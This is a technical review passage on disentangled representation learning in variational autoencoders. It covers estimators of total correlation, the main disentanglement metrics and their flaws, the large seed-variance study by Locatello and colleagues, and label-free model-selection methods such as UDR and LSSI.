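Sampling noise leaves the covariance between two latent dimensions unchanged but increases the variance of each, so the samples are less correlated than the means. Suppose that under a weak penalty, the means of two dimensions each have variance 0.9 and their correlation is 0.9. With a noise variance of 0.1, the samples have a correlation of 0.81. Suppose a stronger penalty then shrinks the variance of the means to 0.2 and raises the noise variance to 0.8, while the correlation of the means rises to 0.95. The correlation of the samples falls to 0.19. The total correlation of the samples falls from 0.53 to 0.02 nats, while that of the means rises from 0.83 to 1.16 nats.

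An almost collapsed dimension gives a more extreme result. Suppose its mean is always one hundredth of another dimension's mean, and the rest of its variance is noise. The samples are then practically independent, but the means are perfectly correlated, and their TC is infinite because TC does not depend on scale. Stronger penalties push more dimensions towards this state, which is a plausible reason for the rise that Locatello and colleagues observed, though their measurements do not isolate this effect. *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion formally, by deriving a bound on the TC of the samples that does not depend on how the means are distributed. A low TC for the samples therefore does not limit how dependent the means can be. The paper identifies this problem in both β-TCVAE and FactorVAE.

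The DIP-VAE-I exception is weaker than it looks because the method penalizes the same covariance used to compute TC from the fitted Gaussian, which almost guarantees a low value. Locatello and colleagues also binned the values of each dimension and measured mutual information between pairs of dimensions, which can detect nonlinear dependence. For DIP-VAE-I, this mutual information rose as the penalty increased, for both the means and the samples.

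### Other measures of dependence

Several alternatives avoid the KL divergence or estimate it in another way. None is both cheap and sensitive to every kind of dependence.

| Measure | Extra cost per step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein total correlation | Training a critic network | Changes with the scale of the code |
| HSIC | One $n \times n$ matrix per dimension | Depends on the kernel width |
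| Neural bound | Training a network | Misses dependence the network has not learned |
| Matrix-based entropy | $n \times n$ matrices and their eigenvalues | Cannot register more than $\log n$ of joint entropy |

*Disentangled Representation Learning with Wasserstein Total Correlation* (Xiao and Wang, 2019) replaces the KL divergence with the Wasserstein-1 distance, the smallest average distance that probability mass must travel to turn the joint distribution into the product of its marginals. The method estimates this distance by training a critic network to maximize the difference between its average output on real codes and on shuffled ones. A gradient penalty keeps the critic's slope close to 1, because otherwise the difference could grow without limit.

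They argue that KL divergence can be infinite for two distributions that are close together but don't overlap, whereas the Wasserstein distance shrinks as they approach each other. This matters less for a VAE than they suggest, because its Gaussian posteriors overlap everywhere. Unlike TC, the new measure also depends on scale, so halving every latent value halves the penalty without making the dimensions any more independent.

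On dSprites, the Wasserstein-based method had a lower reconstruction error than FactorVAE (13.8 against 22.6) but also a lower disentanglement score (0.69 against 0.74). β-TCVAE scored 0.76 with an error of 27.2. On Cars3D and 3D Shapes, the Wasserstein-based method had the highest average score on the same metric, but its lead was smaller than the spread between runs. These results are consistent with a weaker penalty and do not show that Wasserstein distance is a better measure of independence.

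**Kernel measures.** The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) tests whether samples that are close together in one dimension also tend to be close in another. For each dimension, it converts the distances between all pairs of samples into a matrix of similarities, then compares the matrices. With a suitable kernel, such as a Gaussian, the population value is zero only under independence, so HSIC detects the $X^2$ dependence that covariance misses. It needs no adversarial training. The basic form handles two variables, and summing it over pairs of dimensions would miss the dependence in the three-coin example, but a joint version handles more than two variables. A batch of 64 needs only 4,096 similarities per dimension, but 10,000 samples need 100 million. The kernel width sets the scale at which samples count as close, and a poor choice can hide dependence in a finite batch.

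**Neural bounds.** A network can also estimate TC through the identity

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sup_f \Big\{\mathbb{E}_P[f] - \mathbb{E}_Q[e^{f-1}]\Big\}$$

where $P$ is the joint distribution and $Q$ the product of the marginals. Any function $f$ gives a value at or below the true one, and training the network raises it. FactorVAE's average log odds carry no such guarantee, since an overconfident classifier could overestimate TC. A lower bound is convenient for measurement but awkward as a penalty, because the encoder can reduce it by moving dependence to where the network fails to find it.

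Strong dependence is also hard to certify from a small sample. Xiao and Wang cite a result that any high-confidence lower bound on mutual information needs a number of samples exponential in the bound's value. A bound of 10 nats needs on the order of 22,000 samples, far more than a normal batch contains.

*Discovering and decoding latent mean-field structure with variational autoencoders* (2026) uses this approach to estimate how much dependence remains among the observed variables once the latent code is known. TC is a single number, but the trained network also gives a density ratio for every sample. A linear regression on those ratios provides some of the missing detail by indicating which averages and pairwise products account for most of the mismatch.

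TC can also be estimated by adding the mutual information between the first two dimensions, then between that pair and the third, and so on. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), a different group from the one behind β-TCVAE, report in the preprint *Break The Spell Of Total Correlation In β-TCVAE* that these estimates are inaccurate, which they attribute to a mismatch between sampling distributions. The sum is exact for any joint distribution, so the errors must come from estimating its terms.

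**Matrix-based entropy.** Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Deterministic Nonlinear ICA via Total Correlation Minimization with Matrix-Based Entropy Functional*, avoid both a second network and a random encoder. Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to recover independent source signals from mixtures of them. Their method, DDICA, builds a similarity matrix for each recovered source, scales it so that its diagonal sums to 1, and computes an entropy from the eigenvalues $\lambda_n$:

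$$H_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log_2 \sum_n \lambda_n^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = 0.75$$

The joint entropy is computed by multiplying the matrices entry by entry and rescaling the result, and TC is the sum of the single entropies minus the joint entropy. Each entropy ranges from zero, when all $n$ samples coincide, to $\log_2 n$, when they are all far apart. This upper limit biases the TC estimate when there are many dimensions, because the joint entropy reaches $\log_2 n$ while the sum of the single entropies keeps growing. Independent dimensions can therefore appear dependent.

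In 90 simulated trials with three noisy image sources, DDICA's recovered sources had an average spatial similarity of 0.89 to the true ones, compared with 0.84 for the best of eleven linear ICA methods. DDICA performed about as well as three other nonlinear methods, and it only partly separated a strongly nonlinear mixture. Li and colleagues say it had consistently lower errors than two linear methods on a satellite-style image with many colour bands, but in their figures its error was clearly lower for three of the five components, equal for one and slightly higher for one.

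The DDICA paper acknowledges that the matrices scale poorly to large data sets, that results are sensitive to the kernel width, and that small samples can bias the entropies. It includes no tests on dSprites or 3D Shapes, so its results cannot be compared directly with those of FactorVAE and β-TCVAE. Because DDICA's encoder is deterministic, however, the penalty applies to the same code that people use, and the encoder cannot lower TC by adding noise.

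## How is disentanglement scored?

A low total correlation (TC) shows that the latent dimensions are independent, but not that each one matches a factor. The simplest way to check this is with a latent traversal, in which a researcher encodes one image, changes one latent dimension in steps while holding the rest fixed, and decodes each step. If the decoded images show a heart moving and growing at once, that single traversal is enough to show that the dimension mixes position with size.

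A clean row of traversal images is weak evidence of disentanglement, because it covers only one dimension, one starting image and one trained model. Kim and Mnih point out that comparing methods fairly would require traversals from many images, random seeds and stages of training, and that judging them by eye is slow and subjective. In 2018, they saw no alternative to judging by eye for data without known factors. When the factors are known, as in dSprites, researchers can use them to compute scores.

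### Scores that hold one factor fixed

Higgins and colleagues proposed a score along with β-VAE. If x-position has its own dimension, two images with the same x-position should have the same value there. The β-VAE score tests this as follows:

1. Pick a factor at random and draw pairs of images that share its value but differ randomly in every other factor.
2. Encode both images and take the absolute difference between their codes in each dimension.
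3. Average the differences over many pairs, which gives one number per dimension.
4. Train a linear classifier to predict the shared factor from these averages. Its accuracy on new examples is the score.

Locatello and colleagues averaged 64 pairs for each example and used 10,000 examples for training and 5,000 for testing.

Kim and Mnih found a β-VAE that scored 100% on dSprites, with shape left out, although its three active dimensions encoded only x-position, y-position and scale, not orientation. If the average difference is 0 in a dimension whose factor the pairs share and 1.1 in the others, pairs with the same x-position give (0, 1.1, 1.1), and pairs with the same orientation give (1.1, 1.1, 1.1). The classifier can identify orientation by elimination, because it is the only factor that leaves no zero. Even a linear rule can do this. It gives orientation a constant score of −0.5, scores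 each other factor as the negative of the difference in its dimension, and picks the factor with the highest score.

The FactorVAE score, Kim and Mnih's replacement, prevents this by keeping only the index of the dimension that varies least. For a batch $B$ of images that share one factor, it computes

$$\hat v_j = \mathrm{Var}_{x\in B}\left[\frac{\mu_j(x)}{s_j}\right], \qquad j^* = \arg\min_j \hat v_j$$

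where $s_j$ is the standard deviation of dimension $j$ over the whole data set. Each batch casts a vote linking dimension $j^*$ to the shared factor, and each dimension then stands for the factor with the most votes. The score is the proportion of new batches whose factor this rule predicts correctly.

In the model that ignores orientation, a batch with a shared orientation varies in all three dimensions, so which one varies least is random. The majority vote assigns those dimensions to x-position, y-position and scale, so the rule gets every orientation batch wrong and the score drops to 75%. The rule also has no classifier settings to tune.

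The FactorVAE score is still lenient, because it can give full marks to a code that mixes factors. Suppose the heart's positions $x$ and $y$ are scaled to unit variance, and one dimension holds $0.8x + 0.6y$ while another holds $0.8y - 0.6x$. Changing either dimension moves the heart diagonally. With $x$ fixed, the two dimensions have variances of 0.36 and 0.64, and with $y$ fixed, they have variances of 0.64 and 0.36. A different dimension varies least in each case, so the rule always identifies the right factor.

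Julka, Wang and Granitzer (2024), in *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations*, found the same leniency in simulations. As they gradually mixed each of six factors into a neighbouring dimension, neither the β-VAE score nor the FactorVAE score changed.

### Scores built from factor–dimension pairs

The other main scores start from a matrix whose entries measure how much each latent dimension reveals about each factor. Each score then tests one of the two versions of the definition. The mutual information gap (MIG) and SAP test whether each factor is captured by a single dimension, while DCI disentanglement and modularity test whether each dimension captures a single factor.

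MIG, which Chen and colleagues introduced with β-TCVAE, uses mutual information for the entries. For each factor $f_k$ it takes the two dimensions that carry the most information about it:

$$\mathrm{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{I(z_{(1)};f_k) - I(z_{(2)};f_k)}{H(f_k)}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(2)}$ are the best and second-best dimensions for that factor, and $K$ is the number of factors. No dimension can carry more information about a factor than the factor's entropy, so dividing by the entropy keeps each term between 0 and 1.

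The following figures are invented:

| Factor | Entropy (nats) | Best dimension | Second-best | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale (6 values) | 1.79 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.73 |
| x-position (32 values) | 3.47 | 2.8 | 0.3 | 0.72 |

MIG is the average of the two gaps, about 0.72. Suppose the encoder instead copies x-position into two dimensions, each carrying 2.8 nats of information about it. The code loses no information, but the gap for x-position is zero and MIG falls to 0.36. The gap is also zero if the encoder splits the 2.8 nats evenly between the two dimensions, with no overlap.

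Chen and colleagues wanted this strictness because they considered a second informative dimension unnecessary once one dimension models a factor reliably, and because they wanted to penalise codes whose dimensions do not line up with the factors. In the mixed code above, the two dimensions carry roughly 0.66 and 0.38 nats of information about each position, so MIG is about 0.08, although the FactorVAE score is perfect.

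MIG does not penalise a dimension for encoding two factors. Suppose one dimension takes 18 distinct values, one for each combination of shape and scale, and no other dimension carries information about either factor. That dimension determines both factors, so both have the largest possible gap.

Implementations of MIG also differ. Chen and colleagues computed it on sampled codes over the whole data set, while Locatello and colleagues used the encoder's means for 10,000 images and sorted each dimension's values into 20 bins. Twenty bins can carry at most ln 20, or 3.00 nats, of information, so unless the factor is binned too, even a perfect dimension scores only 0.86 for x-position.

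SAP (separated attribute predictability) comes from Kumar and colleagues, who introduced DIP-VAE. It also takes the gap between the best two dimensions, but each entry $S_{jk}$ measures how well dimension $j$ alone predicts factor $k$:

$$\mathrm{SAP} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(S_{(1)k} - S_{(2)k}\big)$$

For a continuous factor, $S_{jk}$ is the squared correlation, so SAP misses nonlinear relationships such as $X^2$. The mixed code scores 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. For a discrete factor, $S_{jk}$ is a classifier's accuracy. Even using a dimension that carries no information about shape, a classifier can be right a third of the time, so the gap for shape cannot be much above 0.67.

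A low MIG or SAP can also mean that the code is nearly empty, as in the linear models that Vu and colleagues studied.

Cian Eastwood and Christopher Williams proposed DCI in 2018 as three separate scores, for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. It trains a model to predict each factor from the whole code and records how much the prediction relies on each dimension. Let $P_{jk}$ be the share of dimension $j$'s importance that goes to factor $k$, and $\rho_j$ the dimension's share of all importance. DCI disentanglement is

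$$D = \sum_j \rho_j\Big(1 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} P_{jk}\log_K P_{jk}\Big)$$

The expression in brackets is 1 minus an entropy. It equals 1 if a dimension matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all $K$ factors. A dimension whose importance is split 0.64 to 0.36 between two of five factors scores 0.59. Two dimensions that both encode only x-position each score 1, because each matters for only one factor. The completeness score applies the same entropy to each factor's importance across dimensions, so it penalises this duplication. Informativeness is the prediction error.

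Modularity, which Karl Ridgeway and Michael Mozer proposed in the same year, returns to mutual information. If $m_{jk}$ is the information that dimension $j$ carries about factor $k$, and $k^*$ is the factor with the largest value, the dimension's score is

$$1 - \frac{\sum_{k\neq k^*} m_{jk}^2}{(K-1)\,m_{jk^*}^2}$$

The final score is the plain average over dimensions. Dividing by $K-1$ makes the score lenient when there are many factors. With five factors, a dimension that is equally informative about two of them gets 0.75, and the dimensions of the mixed code get about 0.92. A dimension with 0.01 nats of information about scale and none about the other factors gets a perfect 1, and the average gives it as much weight as a dimension with far more information.

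### How far the scores agree

Locatello and colleagues computed all six scores for more than 12,000 models on seven data sets and compared how the scores ranked the models. All the scores except modularity were positively correlated. The correlations were strong on dSprites and two of its variants, one with coloured shapes and one with a painting as background, but mild on the other four data sets. The β-VAE and FactorVAE scores agreed closely with each other, as did MIG and DCI disentanglement.

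The second pairing is less stable than the first. Julka and colleagues ranked 45 models trained on 3D Shapes and found that MIG correlated negatively with every other established score. DCI correlated with few of the others, which they suggest may be due to insufficient tuning. Their sample was small and contained only FactorVAE and β-VAE models with fairly weak penalties, so the rankings may depend on small differences. Still, the strong agreement on dSprites does not hold for every collection of models.

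*A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) also found that the best method on 3D Shapes depended on the metric, using three seeds per method. DIP-VAE-II scored highest on DCI (0.867) and the FactorVAE score (0.996), while β-VAE scored highest on MIG (0.169) and SAP (0.224). FactorVAE averaged 0.749 on DCI but only 0.071 on MIG. Codes that spread each factor over several dimensions would produce this pattern, because they can score well on DCI disentanglement but not on MIG. Whether DIP-VAE-II or β-VAE is better here therefore depends on how disentanglement is defined.

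*Enriching Disentanglement* (2023) notes that scores with the same definition of a perfect code can still rank imperfect codes differently. It also warns that some scores combine into a single number whether the factors are separate and whether the code contains them at all.

### Audits and proposed replacements

Julka and colleagues, who proposed EDI, tested the scores on artificial codes with known faults. The table gives part of their results, averaged over 50 seeds. For the last column, they randomly dropped some of the factors' values from the code.

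| Score | Perfect code | One factor in two dimensions | Two factors in one dimension | Information missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE score | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| MIG | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| SAP | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| DCI disentanglement | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.99 |
| DCI completeness | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Modularity | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| EDI modularity | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
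| EDI compactness | 1.00 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

MIG and SAP barely drop when two factors share a dimension, while the FactorVAE score, DCI disentanglement and modularity do not penalize a factor split across two dimensions. MIG and SAP also fall sharply when information is missing, even if the factors remain separate, so a low score does not show which problem the representation has.

Other tests used six factors and six dimensions. As the factors became more mixed, DCI and EDI declined gradually, but MIG and SAP had already reached zero by the point where two dimensions shared a factor equally. When each dimension still matched one factor but the curve relating them became steeper, most scores that sort values into bins fell, and so did DCI with a linear predictor. Most scores needed about 10,000 samples to settle, and DCI needed more.

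EDI divides the information that each dimension carries about a factor by the information that the whole code carries about it. It then subtracts the root mean square of the smaller values from the largest. Dividing by the code's total information makes EDI less sensitive to noise, and a separate explicitness score accounts for that noise. EDI did well in these tests, but its inventors designed them. EDI estimates mutual information by training a neural network, so its scores still depend on how well that network fits the data.

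*Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues, 2023) proposed InfoMEC, which reports modularity, explicitness and compactness separately. Its modularity score, InfoM, divides each entry of the information matrix by the entropy of the corresponding factor. For each dimension, it then divides the largest entry by the sum of that dimension's entries and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1.

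A gap between the two largest entries would ignore all the others. For example, one dimension might have entries of 0.6, 0.3, 0, 0 and 0, and another 0.6, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3. Both have a gap of 0.3, but InfoM is 0.58 for the first and 0.17 for the second.

Compactness applies the same calculation to each factor, and explicitness measures how well a linear model predicts the factors from the whole code. InfoMEC estimates the information in continuous codes from the distances between neighbouring samples instead of binning the codes. It also removes inactive dimensions, which distort the average in the older modularity score.

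Hsu and colleagues found that InfoMEC scores had rank correlations with the matching DCI scores of 0.80 for modularity, 0.77 for explicitness and 0.59 for compactness. The two compactness measures can rank models in opposite orders. On 3D Shapes, β-TCVAE scored higher than Hsu and colleagues' own autoencoder on InfoMEC compactness (0.62 to 0.55) but lower on DCI completeness (0.38 to 0.61). They expected β-TCVAE to do well on compactness because a TC penalty discourages redundant copies of a factor. They consider compactness the least important of the three properties. A code with more active dimensions than factors cannot be both perfectly modular and perfectly compact.

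*DCI-ES* (2022) keeps the three DCI scores and adds two, the size of the representation and its explicitness. Explicitness measures how powerful a model must be to read the factors from the code, using a curve of prediction error against model capacity. A code may contain every factor but store them in a form that only a large network can decode.

*Disentanglement Analysis in Deep Latent Variable Models Matching Aggregate Posterior Distributions* (2025) estimates a direction in the latent space for each factor and computes versions of the FactorVAE score and MIG along those directions. The mixed code could then get a high MIG because its two positions lie along perpendicular directions. These modified scores are reasonable if users can move along any direction, but unlike the originals, they don't test whether each latent dimension has its own meaning.

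None of these proposals has replaced the 2018 scores. *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (2026) reports the FactorVAE score and DCI disentanglement, and a study of robot actions, *GDLAM* (2026), reports modularity, MIG and DCI.

### The list of true factors

Every score above requires someone to choose a list of true factors. The β-VAE and FactorVAE scores also require images that share one chosen factor while the others vary, which usually means having the program that made the images. The remaining scores require only a large set of labelled examples.

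Lists of factors can differ even for the same images. Chen and colleagues treated shape as noise and left it out when they computed MIG on dSprites, while Locatello and colleagues included it, so their MIG values are not directly comparable. *GDLAM* uses seven factors, six for the movement of the end of a robot arm and one for its gripper. Describing the same movements along rotated axes would change the factors and could change the scores.

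The choice of which factors to list can change the score. The earlier example of an independent but entangled code replaced the positions $(x, y)$ in dSprites with $(x, s)$, where $s$ is the remainder of $x + y$ after division by 32. If the listed factors are $x$ and $y$, the first dimension determines $x$, so the gap for $x$ is 1. Neither dimension alone gives any information about $y$, although together they determine it, so the gap for $y$ is 0 and MIG is 0.5. If the listed factors were $x$ and $s$ instead, this code would have a MIG of 1 and the ordinary $(x, y)$ code would have 0.5.

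## How reliably do the learned dimensions match known factors?

The 2018 papers on FactorVAE and β-TCVAE reported that a total correlation (TC) penalty raised disentanglement scores. A much larger study in 2019 found that the scores also depended heavily on the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training images.

### The 2018 experiments

Kim and Mnih trained β-VAE and FactorVAE on dSprites at several penalty strengths, with ten seeds for each. On the disentanglement score they proposed, FactorVAE's best average was about 0.82 (at γ = 40) and β-VAE's was about 0.73 (at β = 4). Reconstruction error was around 45 for both, so FactorVAE did not get its higher score by reconstructing images less accurately.

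With five factors, a model that identifies four perfectly and misses one scores 0.8, and one that misses two scores 0.6. The traversals are consistent with these scores. Both methods found horizontal position, vertical position and scale, but they struggled with orientation and shape, β-VAE especially, and neither captured shape reliably. Kim and Mnih attribute the failure on shape partly to the Gaussian latent dimensions, which are a poor fit for a factor with only three discrete values.

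The best β-VAE run scored 0.814, about the same as the average FactorVAE run, and the best FactorVAE run scored 0.889. If scores at a given penalty strength had a standard deviation of 0.06 across seeds, with averages of 0.82 for FactorVAE and 0.73 for β-VAE, a single β-VAE run would beat a single FactorVAE run about one time in seven.

On 3D Shapes, FactorVAE and β-VAE had similar best average disentanglement scores, but FactorVAE had a slightly lower reconstruction error (3,515 against 3,570). The best run of each method scored 1.00, yet traversals from many seeds showed that both had trouble separating shape from scale.

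Kim and Mnih also tested a stabilised version of InfoGAN on dSprites. They gave it four continuous code entries and one entry with three categories, to match the four ordered factors and the shape. It learned only scale and tended to encode position in the categorical entry. They suggest that InfoGAN may be sensitive to the design of its networks, which they did not tune extensively.

Chen and colleagues measured the mutual information gap (MIG) on dSprites and on synthetic faces whose known factors were two viewing angles and the lighting. β-TCVAE had the highest median MIG, close to the highest score any method reached. Half of its runs scored well, but the rest could still score poorly.

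"Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders" compares MIG directly with TC, averaging both over 40 random initialisations for each value of β. Among β-TCVAE models, lower average TC was strongly correlated with higher average MIG. The correlation was weaker among β-VAE models, which also had lower MIG at the same TC. This is good evidence that the penalty strengths that reduce dependence also tend to improve disentanglement on these data. It does not show that TC can identify the better of two runs at the same β, because averaging over initialisations removes the differences between runs.

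Chen and colleagues also examined traversals on data without known factors. On rendered chairs, they found that β-VAE separated viewing angle, size, leg style and backrest, and that β-TCVAE also separated material and the rotation of swivel legs. On celebrity portraits, they named 15 attributes, but some shared a dimension, such as glasses with moustaches and smiles with shadows.

### The 12,000-model study

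Locatello and colleagues tested six methods: β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE, both versions of DIP-VAE, and AnnealedVAE, which gradually lets the code carry more information. They trained each method at six penalty strengths on seven data sets, with 50 seeds per combination, for a total of 12,600 models. The data sets were dSprites, three harder variants of it, 3D Shapes, Cars3D, and SmallNORB, which contains photographs of toys. All the models had the same convolutional architecture, batch size, and number of training steps. Repeating the study would take about two and a half years on a single graphics processor of the type they used.

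The methods' scores overlapped heavily, and no method was consistently best. A good run with a poor penalty strength often beat a bad run with a good penalty strength.

To separate these influences, Locatello and colleagues ran two regressions for each data set and score. The first predicted a model's score from its method alone and explained 37% of the variance on average. The second used the combination of method and penalty strength and explained 59%. Models with the same method and penalty strength differ only in their random seed, which therefore accounts for the other 41%.

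The results behind these averages differ widely between data sets. The table averages the published percentages over the six disentanglement scores (rows may not add up to 100 because of rounding).

| Data set | Method | Penalty strength | Seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmallNORB | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| dSprites on a painted background | 63% | 14% | 24% |
| dSprites | 34% | 26% | 41% |
| dSprites in random colours | 33% | 31% | 36% |
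| Cars3D | 25% | 16% | 60% |
| 3D Shapes | 20% | 36% | 44% |
| dSprites on a noisy background | 19% | 13% | 68% |

One failing method is enough to raise the percentage for the method, and AnnealedVAE performed poorly on the painted backgrounds. A high percentage therefore does not mean that one method was clearly the best.

Locatello and colleagues conclude that seeds and penalty strengths seem to matter more than the method. Together the two do account for more of the variance, at 63%, but penalty strength alone accounts for 22%, less than the method does. Real differences between methods are therefore still possible, but the study shows that one run, or a few, cannot establish them.

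### Can good settings carry over to new data?

A user with unlabelled data might choose a method and penalty strength on dSprites, which has labels, and reuse them on their own data. Locatello and colleagues simulated this 10,000 times. In each trial, they picked a seed, a data set and a disentanglement score at random and found the combination of method and penalty strength that did best. They then took an already trained model with the same combination and a different seed, and compared it with a model chosen at random.

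| Comparison made on | Chosen combination won or tied |
|---|---|
| Same data set, same score | 80.7% |
| Same data set, different score | 62.6% |
| Different data set, same score | 59.3% |
| Different data set, different score | 54.9% |

Choosing at random would win about 50% of the time. Even on the same data and score, the chosen combination lost almost a fifth of the time. Good settings transferred consistently only between dSprites and its coloured variant, which have the same shapes and movements.

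Another option is to judge each model by quantities that need no labels. Locatello and colleagues tried the reconstruction error, the KL term, the full VAE objective and the TC of the sampled codes. They found some correlations with the disentanglement scores but no clear pattern across data sets. This is compatible with the link between TC and MIG that Chen and colleagues reported, because they compared averages over seeds on only two data sets.

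### Do higher scores make later learning easier?

Researchers had often argued that models trained on a disentangled code would need fewer examples. Locatello and colleagues tested this on a simple task, predicting the true factors from the code. They trained logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees (a model that combines many small decision trees) on 10 to 10,000 labelled examples. They measured efficiency as accuracy with 100 examples divided by accuracy with 10,000.

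Models with higher disentanglement scores were not reliably more efficient. The main exception was on 3D Shapes, where models with higher MIG and DCI disentanglement scores were more efficient when the predictor was an ensemble of decision trees. This is probably because each split in a tree uses one latent dimension, so trees benefit when a factor has its own dimension. Logistic regression can combine dimensions, so it can undo much of the mixing of factors across them.

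The efficiency measure is also flawed, because a poor code can score higher than a much better one. A code that gives 30% accuracy with 100 examples and 33% with 10,000 has an efficiency of 0.91, while one that gives 60% and 90% has an efficiency of only 0.67. Locatello and colleagues found that some AnnealedVAE models looked efficient because their accuracy was low throughout.

Accuracy rose with most disentanglement scores on the dSprites variants and, to some degree, on 3D Shapes. Some of these scores also increase when a code contains more information, so the separation of the factors may not be the cause of the higher accuracy.

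### What the study leaves open

Locatello and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their experiments. They used only images, most of them synthetic, with a few independent factors that took evenly distributed, discrete values. They kept the architecture, number of latent dimensions, optimiser and batch size fixed. They wrote their own versions of the methods and scores because few official ones were available. Their results on downstream learning might change with models that disentangle more reliably, such as those trained with some labels. They did not test other possible benefits of disentanglement, such as interpretability and fairness.

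They fixed the six penalty strengths in advance to avoid biasing the comparison, and acknowledge that other values might have favoured some methods. The choice of values probably mattered for β-VAE on 3D Shapes. The highest β they tested was 16, but Kim and Mnih had obtained their best average score at 24 and their best single run at 32.

### Ranking models without labels

Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, proposed to find good runs by comparing models with one another. They argue that VAEs that disentangle the same data will tend to learn the same dimensions, apart from their order and sign, whereas entangled models will differ. Their method, unsupervised disentanglement ranking (UDR), works as follows:

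1. Train several models at each penalty strength, changing only the seed.
2. Pair each model with others at the same strength. For each pair, measure how strongly every dimension of one model is related to every dimension of the other, ignoring the sign. This gives a matrix $R$.
3. Give the pair a high score if each informative dimension has one strong match in the other model and no others.
4. Take the median of a model's pair scores as its final score.

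For dimensions $a$ of one model and $b$ of the other, the score of a pair is

$$\frac{1}{d_a+d_b}\left[\sum_b \frac{\max_a R(a,b)^2}{\sum_a R(a,b)} + \sum_a \frac{\max_b R(a,b)^2}{\sum_b R(a,b)}\right]$$

where $d_a$ and $d_b$ are the numbers of informative dimensions, meaning those whose KL term exceeds 0.01. Only these dimensions contribute to the outer sums.

Suppose two models each have two informative dimensions. If each dimension correlates at 0.95 with its counterpart in the other model and at 0.05 with that model's other dimension, the pair of models scores 0.90. If one model's code is a 45-degree rotation of the other's, all four correlations are 0.71 and the score falls to 0.35, although the two codes contain the same information.

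Duan and colleagues tested UDR on 5,400 models from the same six methods, reusing trained models from the 2019 study. On dSprites and 3D Shapes, its rankings had an average correlation of 0.54 with those of four labelled scores. The correlation rose to 0.60 when they compared models across all penalty strengths. The labelled scores correlated with one another at 0.67, so UDR agreed with them nearly as closely as they agreed among themselves.

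Model rankings with these correlations still contain many mistakes. If the scores were jointly Gaussian, two randomly chosen models would be in the right order about 71% of the time at a rank correlation of 0.60, and about 74% at 0.67. The tests also pooled models with different penalty strengths, so part of the agreement may come from differences between good and bad strengths, which are easier to detect than differences between good and bad seeds at a single strength.

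UDR does not use a list of true factors, so models can score well with any description they agree on, whether they represent colour by hue and saturation or by red, green and blue. In an example from Duan and colleagues, a β-TCVAE and a β-VAE had similar FactorVAE scores (0.774 and 0.751) but different UDR scores (0.444 and 0.607). The β-VAE, which had the higher UDR score, also had cleaner-looking traversals.

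The rankings also correlated with performance on two later tasks, at 0.8 with the fairness of classifiers trained on the codes and 0.56 with how quickly a reinforcement-learning agent learned a clustering task. The second result is more encouraging than those of the efficiency tests in the 2019 study, but it comes from one agent and one task.

Duan and colleagues list several conditions under which UDR may fail:

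- Disentangled models have to resemble one another more than entangled models do. If training often leads to the same entangled code, UDR will rank that code highly.
- The factors have to be continuous, and the code has to follow them in a consistent direction. Shape in dSprites does not fit this condition.
- A single good model among many bad ones has nothing to match, so UDR cannot detect it.
- Models that capture only some of the factors often score higher than models that capture all of them, because they tend to separate those few more cleanly.

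The method also takes a lot of compute because it requires many models, but five comparisons per model may be enough. For β-VAE on dSprites, its scores' correlation with the β-VAE score was 0.51 with five comparisons and 0.61 with 45.

### A label-free index from 2026

A more recent proposal looks at which parts of the output each latent dimension changes. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) introduces both a model, bfVAE, and an index of how well its dimensions are separated. The model combines FactorVAE's penalty with a target $C$ for the KL term, and training minimises

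$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] + \beta\,\big|\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big) - C\big| + \gamma\,\mathrm{TC}(z)$$

The target starts at zero and rises during training, which lets the amount of information in the code increase gradually. With β = 1 and $C = 0$, the model is FactorVAE.

The index, called LSSI, uses traversals of each latent dimension to record how much every output feature changes. A feature is a column in a table or a pixel in an image. This gives a matrix $A$ with one row $A_k$ per dimension. After matching the dimensions across several training runs and averaging the matrices, one computes

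$$\mathrm{LSSI} = c_1 c_2\,\frac{\sum_{k<j}\lVert A_k - A_j\rVert_1}{\sum_{k<j}\big(\lVert A_k\rVert_1 + \lVert A_j\rVert_1\big)}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values. The fraction is 1 if no two dimensions change the same feature and 0 if all dimensions change the same features equally. The factor $c_1$ lowers the index if the dimensions leave many features unexplained, and $c_2$ lowers it if one or two dimensions do most of the work. A second version of the index takes $A$ from a sparse regression of the codes on the input features.

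LSSI thus assumes that different factors affect different features. This assumption is reasonable for some tabular data but not for most images. In a perfect dSprites code, one dimension moves the shape sideways and another moves it up and down. Averaged over the data set, both change pixels all over the frame, so their rows in $A$ are nearly the same and the index is low. The index also averages over runs, so it is better suited to comparing methods or settings than to choosing a seed.

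The 2026 paper checked LSSI against labelled scores on two simulated tables, one with 15 features and four factors and the other with 100 features and six factors. It reports that higher LSSI consistently went with higher labelled scores, but its results include exceptions. On the smaller table, β-VAE had the lowest LSSI of six methods (0.366) but the third-highest FactorVAE score (0.89). The regression version gave the same β-VAE models 0.906. On the larger table, four methods besides bfVAE had FactorVAE scores of 0.99 or 1.00, so the scores barely distinguished these methods.

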